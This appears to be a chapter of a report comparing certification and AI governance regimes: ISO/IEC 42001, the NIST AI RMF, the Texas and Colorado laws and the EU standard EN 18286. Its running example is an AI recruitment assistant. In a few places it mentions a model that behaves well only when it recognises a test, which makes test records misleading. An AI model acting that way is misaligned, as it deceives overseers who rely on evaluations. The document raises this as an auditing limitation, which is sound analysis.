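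To estimate the effect of certification, Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified sites with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed over time. For example, if injuries fell from ten a year to seven at certified sites and from ten to nine at the matched sites, they would attribute two of the three avoided injuries to certification. From the real data, they estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases involving a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. The method can still give a misleading estimate if something else changed at the same time, for example if a new manager tightened safety and also applied for the certificate.

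A larger Danish study found that workplaces adopting certified safety systems were already safer before certification, and found no later improvement. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 of these workplaces with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not adopt such systems. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was 14% lower two years before certification and practically the same, 15% lower, three years after it. The researchers found no fall in reportable accidents overall either. They accept that certification may have had an effect before its official date, because workplaces may have made their improvements while preparing for it.

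*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, were afterwards far less likely to go out of business. An earlier version of the paper adds that the survivors grew faster in sales, employment and payroll. Good management could explain these results, but so could customers' preference for certified suppliers.

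A buyer may not care which explanation is right. If safer firms tend to hold certificates, the buyer can use certificates to find them, even if certification didn't make them safer. But a government that makes certification compulsory can't rely on selection, because the worse firms have to get certified too. Firms adopted OHSAS 18001 and ISO 9001 voluntarily, but PIP needed TÜV's approval to sell its implants in Europe.

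These studies also measured worker injuries and how companies fared, not the safety of their products, so their results are not a success rate for product safety. An average improvement of 20% could also occur even if a few firms faked their compliance.

### From implants to AI

An AI company could mislead its ISO/IEC 42001 auditors in much the same way, since they too work mainly from records and interviews and usually announce their visits. But an auditor could make the kind of comparison TÜV missed. Suppose the recruitment firm's server logs show that employers used eight versions of the assistant during the year, but its files contain test reports for only five. Either the firm released three versions untested or it lost the reports. The auditor can find this gap without deciding what makes a shortlist fair.

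Product testing is harder to apply to AI. A laboratory can open an implant, analyse the gel and compare it with the design file. Because PIP used both gels, testing one implant might have missed the fraud, but testing a few more would probably have caught it. If a share p of the implants contains the wrong gel, the chance that n random samples all contain the right one is (1 − p)ⁿ. With half the implants affected, five samples would miss the fraud only about 3% of the time, if the auditors chose the samples themselves.

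Auditors need to test only one copy of a piece of software, but the assistant's behaviour depends on the job applications it receives, and they can try only a small fraction of those that employers will upload. They also need to know what counts as a failure. A firm can specify that the assistant must read two-column CVs, or that its recommendation rates for men and women must not differ by more than a set amount. There is no agreed specification for how it should weigh a career break, let alone for a model's aims.

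PIP's managers knew what was in the implants, so investigators only had to uncover what they were hiding. But if an AI model behaves well only when it recognises a test, everyone at the company may sincerely believe test records that are misleading.

Surgeons could also see and report ruptured implants, and their reports helped bring the inspectors to PIP's factory. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection and can't tell whether the assistant has turned down hundreds of similar people for the same bad reason. To find out, the firm or the employers would have to collect and compare the results.

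## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework: guidance across a system's life

The AI Risk Management Framework is free, voluntary guidance for organisations that build, buy or use AI. The US Congress ordered it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST developed it over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government.

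NIST wrote the framework for all sectors and uses of AI. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) lists the qualities NIST wants in an AI system: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness, with harmful bias managed. The framework describes the work an organisation should do to find out how its system performs and decide how to respond to the results. It sets no minimum level for any of the qualities.

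### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions, which contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result, for example that the organisation has determined and documented how much risk it will tolerate.

Govern covers the organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture. The firm that sells the recruitment assistant would keep an inventory of its AI systems, make its executives responsible for decisions about risk, and plan how to retire a system safely.

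Under Map, the firm establishes the context by recording what the assistant is for, who will use it, which laws apply and the limits of the assistant's knowledge. It also examines parts from other companies, including the supplier's model, and estimates the likelihood and size of each possible effect on people. The firm should then know enough to decide whether to go ahead, and NIST allows that the job may not need AI.

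Measure is the largest function, with 22 subcategories. The firm chooses metrics, tests the assistant before release and regularly afterwards, and collects reports from users and affected people. Under Manage, it decides whether the assistant should go into use and whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each risk. It also needs a way to switch the assistant off if its results don't match its intended use.

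NIST applies these functions across a lifecycle that runs from planning and design, through data collection, model building and testing, to deployment and monitoring. Different people, whom NIST calls AI actors, work at each stage. In the recruitment example, the supplier's engineers collect the data and train the model, the firm's staff build the assistant around it, and recruiters operate it. NIST acknowledges in the Core that people in charge of one part often can't see or control the others.

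An organisation can adapt the framework to its own circumstances in a *profile*. NIST gives hiring, criminal justice and lending as examples of sectors that could have one. A profile can also cover a technology, or compare an organisation's present practice with its goals. The recruitment firm's current profile might record that it compares results for men and women before each release, and its target profile might add people with career breaks. The firm can use the difference between the two to list the work it needs to do. NIST's own Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, describes risks particular to generative AI and suggests actions for managing them.

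### Testing for bias under Measure 2.11

Under Measure 2.11, a single line in the Core, the organisation evaluates fairness and bias, "as identified in the map function", and documents the results. The recruitment firm would need to do a good deal of work to meet this measure.

Suppose that under Map the firm identified applicants with career breaks as a group at risk. It could then run the assistant on 2,000 old applications, 400 of them from people with a break. If the assistant recommends 60 of these 400 people (15%) and 320 of the other 1,600 (20%), the gap is five percentage points. A different sample would give a somewhat different gap, and NIST recommends reporting such uncertainty. The standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85/400 + 0.20 × 0.80/1,600), or about two points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly one to nine points.

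This gap doesn't yet show that the assistant penalises career breaks, because people who have taken one may also have less experience. To separate the two effects, the testers could copy the 400 applications and change the dates so that the break disappears but the total years of work stay the same. If the assistant now recommends 80 of the copies, the break itself probably explains the gap. The testers should run each version several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same application.

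The firm would then document the test set, the metrics and the tools. Under Measure 1.3, it would involve people who did not develop the assistant, although they can be the firm's own employees.

Neither Measure 2.11 nor the rest of the framework sets a maximum gap between groups. A firm that finds a five-point difference and records it properly has done what the subcategory describes. It then decides what to do about the gap under the Manage function, based on a risk tolerance it sets for itself. Discrimination law may limit the gap it can accept, and Govern 1.1 covers understanding and managing legal requirements.

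The wording also ties the test to what the firm found under Map. If nobody at the firm thought of career breaks, Measure 2.11 gives no specific reason to test for them. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness when an impact assessment omits a group. Other parts of NIST's Measure function could still catch the omission, because they cover unanticipated risks and a process for affected people to report problems and appeal. For example, a rejected applicant might mention a career break in a complaint.

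None of the 72 subcategories concerns the aims a model has acquired in training. But Measure 1.1 advises organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure. If a developer can't tell whether its model behaves well only when it recognises a test, following this advice would mean recording that uncertainty. The record would not assure anyone that the model is aligned, but it would keep readers from mistaking good test scores for that assurance.

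### What "lifecycle" covers

NIST's guidance covers a system's life, but the Govern function, which has 19 of the 72 subcategories, is about the organisation. NIST says Govern applies to all stages of an organisation's risk management, while the other functions can apply to a particular system and at particular stages of its life.

The framework's Govern function overlaps heavily with ISO/IEC 42001. NIST has published a table that matches the framework's subcategories with clauses in the final draft of that standard. For example, it pairs Govern 1.5, on monitoring and periodic review, with the clauses on repeating risk and impact assessments. A firm that holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has probably done much of the work under Govern.

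The other functions aren't strictly about the system either. Map includes the organisation's mission and risk tolerance. Measure 2.9 covers explaining and validating the model, and Manage 3.2 covers monitoring the pre-trained models an organisation builds on. Someone who hears that a company "uses the NIST framework" therefore needs to ask what the company applied it to. In a presentation, NIST gave the examples of a bank applying the framework to facial recognition for new customers and a city government applying it to all its AI tools.

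"Lifecycle" is still a fair label for what the framework adds, because it treats the assistant's testing, release decision, monitoring and eventual retirement as continuous work. NIST advises returning to earlier steps as conditions change. A product test examines the assistant at one moment, whereas an organisation that follows the framework should be able to show why it released the assistant, what it has learned since and what it changed as a result.

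### Why there is no certificate

NIST deliberately did not write a fixed set of requirements, which a certifier would need to check against. According to the Core, its actions "do not constitute a checklist". Organisations may choose which categories to use, and once they have a governance structure, they can carry out the functions in any order. The Playbook, a companion document with suggested actions, is also voluntary.

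A consultant can still compare a company's practices with the 72 subcategories and write a report. A customer could turn the guidance into requirements by writing all 72 into a contract, but would then have to decide what counts as meeting each one. NIST's text doesn't specify, for example, when a bias evaluation is good enough.

### Legal credit in Texas and Colorado

Following NIST's guidance can nonetheless help a company avoid liability in Texas. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* prohibits, among other things, developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. A defendant is not liable if it discovers its own violation in certain ways. One is an internal review, but this counts only if the defendant "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk management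 framework for AI. Defendants that discover a violation through testing or outside feedback do not have to show that they follow a framework.

The law has been in force since 1 January 2026 (codified text, Texas Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Protection*, 2025). Only the attorney general can sue under it, and a company has 60 days after a notice to correct a violation. Ferraro and Saber's *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (2025) describes the law as prohibiting only a few intentional harms while giving the state wider powers to investigate.

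The recruitment firm might never need the defence, because if the assistant disadvantages people with career breaks, most of whom are women, that alone does not prove intent under the Texas law. The attorney general's investigatory powers could matter more. After a complaint, the attorney general can ask for the metrics the firm uses, the assistant's known limitations and a description of its monitoring, which the firm would have ready if it had followed NIST's guidance.

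If a case depended on the defence, a court would have to decide what substantial compliance means for a document without a pass mark. The court would judge compliance after the violation, whereas a certifier judges it before issuing a certificate. Because the law refers to the latest version of the document, NIST can also change the test for Texas companies without a vote in the state legislature.

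Colorado went further in 2024 and then changed course. Its first AI law, as the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises it, offered an affirmative defence, which let a company avoid liability by proving that it had complied with a recognised risk management framework and taken steps to discover and correct violations. NYU's *Recently Enacted AI Law in Colorado* says the NIST framework would count, but warns that companies might find the defence hard to use because such frameworks are so detailed. The lack of a pass mark seems at least as serious a problem, since a company could do a great deal of work and still not know whether it had done enough.

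Colorado replaced the law before it took effect, so the defence was never tested. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), gives companies no credit for following a framework. Byte Back (2026) notes that a 60-day period for correcting violations replaces the old defence. The attorney general can withhold this period from companies that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly.

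The new law requires companies to notify people and keep records. An employer must tell job applicants that it uses an automated tool in its decisions. If it rejects an applicant, it must explain the tool's role within 30 days, and the applicant can ask for a human to reconsider, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) wrote in *A view from DC* that he still expected the law to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine had noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations.

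### The revision and the drafts of 2026

NIST is revising version 1.0. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. One category under Govern covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce, so it seems likely to be changed or removed. The instruction, as NIST reports it, does not mention fairness or bias in AI systems, which Measure 2.11 covers.

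NIST has been adding documents to supplement the framework. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on the use of AI in critical infrastructure. The profile will recommend practices to operators that are considering AI. A power company, for instance, could use it when deciding whether to let an AI system help run its network.

Other drafts deal more directly with models and systems. NIST sought comments until the end of March on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which covers how to test language models and AI agents with automated benchmarks. In July NIST published draft templates for public documentation of datasets and models. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026), NIST plans to pass the final draft to a standards organisation, which could develop it into a voluntary standard.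 If model suppliers adopted such templates, the recruitment firm could compare an old model's documentation with a new one's, item by item.

In August NIST published NIST AI 200-2, a draft on building evaluations for organisations that test AI systems against their own objectives. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The assessment combines several "events" and tools to produce data on the qualities the organisation wants to measure. The recruitment firm might use its 400 edited applications in one event and, in another, watch recruiters work with the assistant to see how often they overrule it.

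This would help a firm that has reached Measure 2.11 and doesn't know how to start. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts the method with one-size-fits-all tests, and Marks's *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (2026) also stresses its flexibility. Because the method is flexible, two firms selling similar assistants could each follow it carefully and produce results that an employer can't compare. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

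### Whether the framework makes AI safer

Critics can point out that the framework is voluntary, sets no thresholds and has little evidence behind it. NIST's roadmap for version 1.0 partly supports this criticism, because its list of future work includes measuring the framework's effectiveness and developing guidance on how an organisation should set a reasonable risk tolerance. Without that guidance, a firm can choose a tolerance that its product already meets.

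Evidence of the framework's effects will also be harder to collect than it was for certified standards. Viswanathan and colleagues could compare workplaces with and without a safety certificate because certifiers had records of which ones held it. Organisations can use the NIST framework without telling anyone, and two that say they use it may have chosen entirely different subcategories. If a study found no difference between users and non-users, the reason might only be that "using the framework" has little definite meaning.

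The framework can be used for AI systems that nobody would pay to have certified. An employer that builds a small screening tool for its own vacancies, for example, has no customers asking for proof, and an audit might cost more than the tool. The employer could still spend an afternoon on the Map function and discover that the tool would reject people who had taken parental leave. It could also use ISO/IEC 42001, but the NIST framework is easier to start with because it is free and the employer can take only the parts that are useful.

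The lack of thresholds can be defended here, as in ISO/IEC 42001, on the grounds that no single figure would suit every use. But a profile could recommend a figure for one use, such as a maximum gap in selection rates for hiring, and employers could require sellers to meet it. Somebody would still have to agree on the number and check the results, and the profile would then function much like a product standard.

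### When the supplier replaces the model

The framework addresses the replacement of a model more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. Manage 3.2 covers monitoring a system's pre-trained models, and Manage 4.1 includes managing changes after release. If the supplier of the recruitment firm's model brings out a new one, the firm should return to Map and ask whether the new model changes the risks. It would then repeat its tests, including the one with the 400 edited applications, and decide again whether to release the system.

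The firm can do much of this quickly because it kept the old test set. If the gap for career breaks has grown from five points to nine, the firm can keep using the old model for as long as the supplier offers it, change the assistant's instructions, or withdraw the assistant until it finds a solution. Govern 6.2 also covers contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party AI systems. The firm would need such a plan if the supplier had already switched off the old model.

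The firm has no certificate to lose if it does none of this. Its old test results remain accurate for the old model, but a buyer who sees them without a version number could easily mistake them for evidence about the new one.

Colorado's new law would at least require the firm to notify employers there that use its tool of a "material update" within a reasonable time. Such updates include new model parameters that are likely to affect the tool's results in its intended use. The firm must also keep records of versions for at least three years. A rejected applicant can ask which version the employer used.

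The supplier may have no such duty to the firm. The law covers makers of components designed, marketed or contracted for use in these decisions, which might not include makers of general-purpose language models. The firm would then have to report a change that nobody had to tell it about, but only if it knew or reasonably should have known the change's effects.

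## EN 18286: an organisational standard inside a product law

In the EU, the firm that sells the recruitment assistant will need a quality management system whether or not its customers ask for one. Article 17 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have one, and recruitment is a high-risk use. The firm counts as the provider because it sells the assistant under its own name.

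EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the Act, sets requirements for this quality management system. It therefore covers the organisations that supply AI systems, although the Act is about the systems themselves.

CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI wrote the standard. National standards bodies could comment on the draft from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, and BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) announced publication on 24 July. The European Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The tracker lists the standard as "in force" from that day, but following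 it is still voluntary, and the citation changed only what a provider can gain by doing so.

### Why the law looks at the organisation

A high-risk system must comply with the Act when the provider puts it on the market, and an assessor could check some of this by examining the assistant then. But the Act also covers what the provider does afterwards. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft circulated for comment, gives a provider at most 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if the incident involves critical infrastructure. A breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, so the firm might have to report unlawful discrimination by its assistant, and testing the software could not show whether the firm would do so in time.

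Article 17 lists 13 elements that the quality management system must have. They include a strategy for complying with the law, design control, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale, incident reporting, record-keeping and a scheme for who is accountable for what.

For most high-risk systems, including the recruitment assistant, the provider checks all this itself. Smith explains that a notified body has to assess the quality management system only in certain cases, such as some biometric systems. The recruitment firm can therefore approve its own quality management system, whereas PIP needed TÜV's approval before it could sell its implants.

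AI in a medical device gets more outside scrutiny. The quality management system is only one of three parts of the assessment that BSI (2026) lists for these products. The others are the technical documentation and verification of the AI models and datasets.

### Whose objectives count

ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives", according to the scope published by DIN (2025), the German standards body. The organisation chooses those objectives itself.

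The draft of EN 18286 defines quality as the characteristics that fulfil regulatory requirements, and a quality objective as a measurable goal for meeting those requirements throughout a system's life. According to a note in the draft, quality in ISO 9001 also includes what customers expect. Smith writes that the draft's narrower definition surprises many people who don't know regulatory quality management.

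Suppose the firm wants its assistant to halve the time recruiters spend on each vacancy. That could be an AI objective under ISO/IEC 42001, but it would not be a quality objective under EN 18286, because the Act doesn't require faster recruitment. Keeping a usable log for every shortlist would be a quality objective, since the Act requires record-keeping.

### Which risks count

ISO/IEC 42001 starts from risks to the firm's AI objectives, whereas the draft of EN 18286 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm means damage to people's health, interference with their fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment. An applicant's unfair loss of a job opportunity could therefore count as harm, but the firm's loss of a customer normally would not.

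To judge how severe a risk to fundamental rights is, the provider considers how many people it could affect, whether any of them are under 18, and whether the harm could be undone. The provider doesn't have to express severity as a number.

Suppose the assistant overlooks applicants with career breaks, but employers are happy with the people they hire and sales are good. A careful firm would find the problem under either standard, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an impact assessment. But it would judge the risk differently under each, because ISO/IEC 42001 lets the firm set its own criteria for acceptable risk, while EN 18286 requires risk management aimed at a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

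The firm still decides which risks are acceptable, however. The draft requires it to keep checking that the risks remain acceptable "as determined by the provider's AI risk management system". The Act limits what the firm can decide, but EN 18286 gives no figure for how many qualified applicants an assistant may overlook. Two sellers could both follow the standard and choose different limits, as they could under ISO/IEC 42001.

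EN 18286 gives a provider less freedom over which requirements to follow than ISO/IEC 42001, which lets an organisation decide which of 38 controls it needs and justify leaving out the rest. According to Smith, a harmonised standard cannot leave such choices to the provider, so EN 18286 has no list of controls to select from. It still allows some flexibility through phrases such as "as applicable" and "proportionate to the risk".

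Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the draft has no clause requiring an organisation to carry out internal audits. It requires regular reviews of the quality management system and mentions internal audits only as something those reviews should draw on. A firm like the recruitment company, which has no outside auditor, might therefore not be audited at all.

### How closely the standard is tied to each product

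The draft defines the scope of a quality management system as a set of AI systems and boundaries such as the departments and processes involved. One set of documents describes the management system for all the AI systems, but each AI system needs its own requirements, tests, technical documentation, instructions for use and monitoring.

The provider has to translate the law into features that its engineers can build and test. The Act requires human oversight, for example, so the provider might require that a recruiter can overrule any recommendation. Its specification could then call for a button on every applicant's page and a log entry each time somebody uses it. The provider *verifies* the specification by checking that the button works and the log is correct. It also *validates* the assistant for its intended purpose, perhaps by watching 50 recruiters handle applications for which it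 has set the assistant to give bad recommendations. If the provider requires at least 45 of them to overrule those recommendations and only 30 do, the assistant fails validation even though the button works.

The draft requires the firm to set numerical limits, ranges or other suitable measures for accepting test results, and to complete validation before releasing the assistant. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires test criteria, but an organisation can derive them from its own objectives. Under EN 18286, the firm should be able to trace each criterion to a legal requirement or an identified risk.

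The provider must also be able to identify each version of a system, link it to the right documents and trace it to the businesses that received it. The draft recommends, but does not require, linking each version to the specific AI models inside it. This link would let an authority that received a complaint find out which model had produced a shortlist. AI developers' ISO/IEC 42001 certificates generally do not list model versions.

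The draft also counts a quality management system as effective only when both it and the AI systems in its scope meet the applicable requirements. If the assistant keeps failing to meet legal requirements, the firm can't defend its quality management system by showing that staff followed every procedure.

The standard is still about an organisation, though, and a firm could write poor tests and run them faithfully. As with ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, a firm using it can miss a group that nobody there thought of. The draft's advice on consulting the people a system affects is a partial remedy. In an example about recruitment, it calls consulting workers and their representatives "essential" for knowing which impacts to investigate. But the example illustrates a clause under which the provider only "should consider" consultation, so a firm that considers it and decides against it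 breaks no requirement.

The approach is also hard to extend to a model's aims. The firm must be able to verify or validate every requirement it sets for the assistant. It can do this for a limit on the difference in recommendation rates, but not for a requirement that the model care about treating applicants fairly, because there is no settled test for that.

### Why Europe did not use the ISO standard

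ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, while EU lawmakers were still finishing the Act. European standards bodies often adopt international standards, and adopting this one would have saved time. But according to Smith, the Commission's AI Office said in May 2024 that the ISO standard did not fully match the Act as adopted. The European bodies approved work on a separate standard in October 2024.

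The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, set out the reasoning in a 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. The brief argues that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while standards for the Act must prioritise the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. To complement the international standards' focus on organisations, it also calls for standards that centre on systems and products and cover a product from conception until after its sale, when the provider may update it.

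The JRC's contrast fairly describes where each approach begins, but ISO/IEC 42001 does require an organisation to assess how its AI could affect individuals. The larger difference for a regulator is that, under that standard, the organisation decides which effects to accept and which controls to leave out. A legal presumption based on such a standard would let the regulated companies make some of the lawmakers' decisions.

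The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) sets a similar condition. Under recital 16, harmonised standards may draw fully or partly on ISO or IEC standards, but should do so only if the standards bodies can ensure compatibility with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions, objectives and obligations. ISO/IEC 42001 would have been hard to reconcile with this condition because its risk assessment starts from the organisation's objectives, while the Act defines risk in terms of harm. The committee was already working on its own standard by June 2025, so the recital explains the policy but can't have prompted the committee's decision to write that standard.

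The committee reused parts of ISO/IEC 42001. The clauses on leadership and policy are modified versions of the ISO clauses, and the clause on documenting nonconformities is identical. The draft also has a table matching the main clauses of the two standards. A firm already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can therefore build on its existing work, but it would need to rewrite its objectives and risk assessment.

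Europe then adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as well. According to BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), the European edition has no technical differences from the original. EVS (2026), the Estonian standards body, lists it as valid from April 2026, with "None" under directives or regulations. A company can follow it for its own benefit or because customers want the certificate, but doing so gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. A company that sells high-risk systems in Europe and has customers elsewhere may well have to follow both standards, and the cost will be hardest on small firms.

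### How far the presumption reaches

For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk AI. Those requirements concern the system itself, including its data, logs, human oversight and accuracy. Article 17, which EN 18286 supports, is in Section 3 with the other duties of providers. Read literally, Article 40(1) therefore gives providers no presumption of conformity with Article 17.

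The Commission's request reflects the same division. Its recital on Article 40 says the presumption covers Articles 9 to 15, but the request also asks for standards on Article 17. The draft standard is inconsistent about Article 17. Its definitions place the Act's "essential requirements" in Section 2, but Annex ZA, which matches the standard's clauses to the law, lists Article 17 as one of them and states that the presumption covers everything it lists.

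One can reasonably argue for the wider reading. The Commission requested a standard for Article 17, received one and cited it, and most of that effort would have no legal effect if the presumption stopped at Section 2. A provider must also verify its quality management system against Article 17 as part of the conformity assessment for each high-risk system. Against this, the lawmakers explicitly extended Article 40(1) to the duties of general-purpose model providers and could have added Article 17 too. Smith, writing about the draft, expected only that the standard would "hopefully" confer the presumption for Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes a clearer route to demonstrating conformity with the Act, especially Article 17, which would be true on either reading.

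If the presumption applies, an authority that doubts the firm's quality management system must show where it falls short of Article 17; otherwise, the firm must show that its system meets the article. The firm would probably use the same documents in both cases, and an authority would probably take a cited standard seriously as evidence. A cautious firm can avoid relying on the presumption by recording how it meets each of Article 17's 13 elements.

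Annex ZA also limits what the standard covers. The draft annex lists all 13 elements and Article 72, on monitoring after sale, but the element on risk management is covered only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9. The annex excludes Article 17(2), which lets providers adapt the quality management system to their size, so a small firm that simplifies its procedures has to justify that under the Act itself.

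The draft claims to cover only one sentence of Section 2, the first in Article 11(1), which requires a provider to draw up technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. The presumption applies to this sentence even on the narrow reading of Article 40(1). The draft doesn't claim to cover the rest of Article 11, which specifies what the documentation must contain. The Commission had asked the standards bodies to cover Article 11 in full, particularly through the standard on quality management.

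### What the recruitment firm may presume

If the published annex follows the draft, the firm can presume that it meets the duty to draw up technical documentation and keep it current. On the wider reading of Article 40(1), it can also presume that its quality management system meets Article 17. The presumption comes from following the standard, so the firm doesn't need a certificate, which would only help to show that it follows the standard. BSI, however, calls certification to EN 18286 "one potential avenue for presumed conformity".

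The firm may not presume that the assistant is accurate, that recruiters can oversee it effectively, or that its data are suitable. Publicity for the standard could easily give a buyer a different impression. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) lists human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity among the matters the standard addresses. EN 18286 requires a provider to have procedures for meeting the law in these areas, but the draft's Annex ZA lists none of the Act's requirements for the areas themselves as covered by the standard.

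For those, the firm can use the separate standards on subjects such as risk management, data, logging and robustness once the Commission has cited them. Until then, or if it prefers its own methods, it must document and justify the methods it uses and supply objective evidence that the assistant meets each requirement. It has some time to prepare, because an amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) summarises.

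Any presumption can also be rebutted. If an authority found that the assistant's test records didn't match the versions on sale, the firm could not rely on its well-written testing procedures.

### What must happen when the model is replaced

Suppose the supplier announces a new model and a date for switching off the old one. The draft requires the firm to have a procedure for managing changes to the assistant. The firm must review how the new model affects the risks, deal with any it has not already documented and accepted, close gaps in its monitoring, and update the technical documentation. It must also validate the changed assistant before release, even if the change is legally minor.

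The firm must then decide whether the replacement is a *substantial modification*, which would require a new conformity assessment. Under the Act, this is a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The decision is difficult, and *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, illustrates it with a system for evaluating job candidates.

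The firm can plan the replacement in advance. The draft allows *pre-determined changes*, which a provider assesses before they happen and describes in its technical documentation. The description can include the expected changes in performance, the steps for making the change, the tests and their limits, and the risks.

The firm might have written that any new model must find at least 60% of suitable applicants, and that the gap in recommendation rates between people with and without career breaks must not exceed six percentage points. If the new model finds 68% of suitable applicants but has a gap of nine points, it fails the second requirement, so the firm can't treat it as the change it had planned. The firm could adjust the assistant's instructions and test again, or keep the old model while it is still available. If it wants to release the assistant with the larger gap, it must first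 show that this risk is acceptable and that the assistant still complies with the Act.

The draft also suggests assessing the cumulative effect of all planned changes. If the firm had instead allowed each new model to be up to two points worse than the last, three replacements could each have passed and together widened the gap by six points.

It is uncertain how much a firm can plan for a model that doesn't exist yet. The draft's example is a system that keeps learning after sale, where the provider can study the learning process beforehand. A new language model from a supplier could differ in ways the firm's tests don't measure. A sentence in the documentation saying the firm may change models from time to time would probably not be enough.

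The supplier could also change the model without warning. The draft requires the firm to keep supplied components under the control of its quality management system, monitor its suppliers, and have procedures for promptly identifying changes in risk. A small firm has little power over a large AI developer, but it can choose a supplier that offers fixed versions, ask for a contract that requires notice of changes, and run the same set of test applications every night. If the results shift although the firm has changed nothing, it should investigate.

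A notified body visited PIP's factory for years without finding the fraud. The recruitment firm may have no outside auditor, so if it skips the nightly tests, the first outsider to notice could be an authority following up a rejected applicant's complaint.

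## The European standards for the high-risk system itself

EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, while most of the other standards for the AI Act cover what the provider sells, which for the recruitment firm is the assistant. CEN and CENELEC had published none of these other standards by early December 2026, so a provider can study the drafts, but following them gives no presumption of conformity.

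In its 2025 request, the European Commission asked for standards on ten subjects and tied each one to an article of the Act:

| Subject | Article | Standard and stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228, draft sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| Quality and governance of data | 10 | prEN 18284, and prEN 18283 on bias, both drafts |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1, draft sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
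| Information for deployers | 13 | prEN 18229-2, draft |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3, draft |
| Accuracy | 15(3) | In preparation, including prEN 18281 on computer vision |
| Robustness | 15(4) | In preparation |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | prEN 18282, draft sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286, published in July 2026 and cited in October |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | In preparation |

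"prEN" marks a draft European standard. At the enquiry stage, national standards bodies collect comments on the draft and vote on it. The committee has rearranged the 18229 series. Part 2 was once going to cover accuracy and robustness, but Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, now lists logging, transparency and human oversight as parts 1 to 3. A draft's title is therefore a more reliable way to find it than its number.

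### Risks, and who sets the limit

The draft on risk management describes a process that runs throughout a system's life. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, the provider identifies the system's hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, controls those risks, and monitors whether the controls work. The draft does not cover risks to the provider's own business.

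The recruitment firm might set a limit of three percentage points on the difference in recommendation rates between people with and without career breaks. It would have to choose that limit itself, because the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", as DIN quotes its scope. Article 9 of the Act is stricter in one respect, because it requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. A firm that could easily reach two points should therefore not stop at three. Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand, so the firm can't pick its limit after seeing the results.

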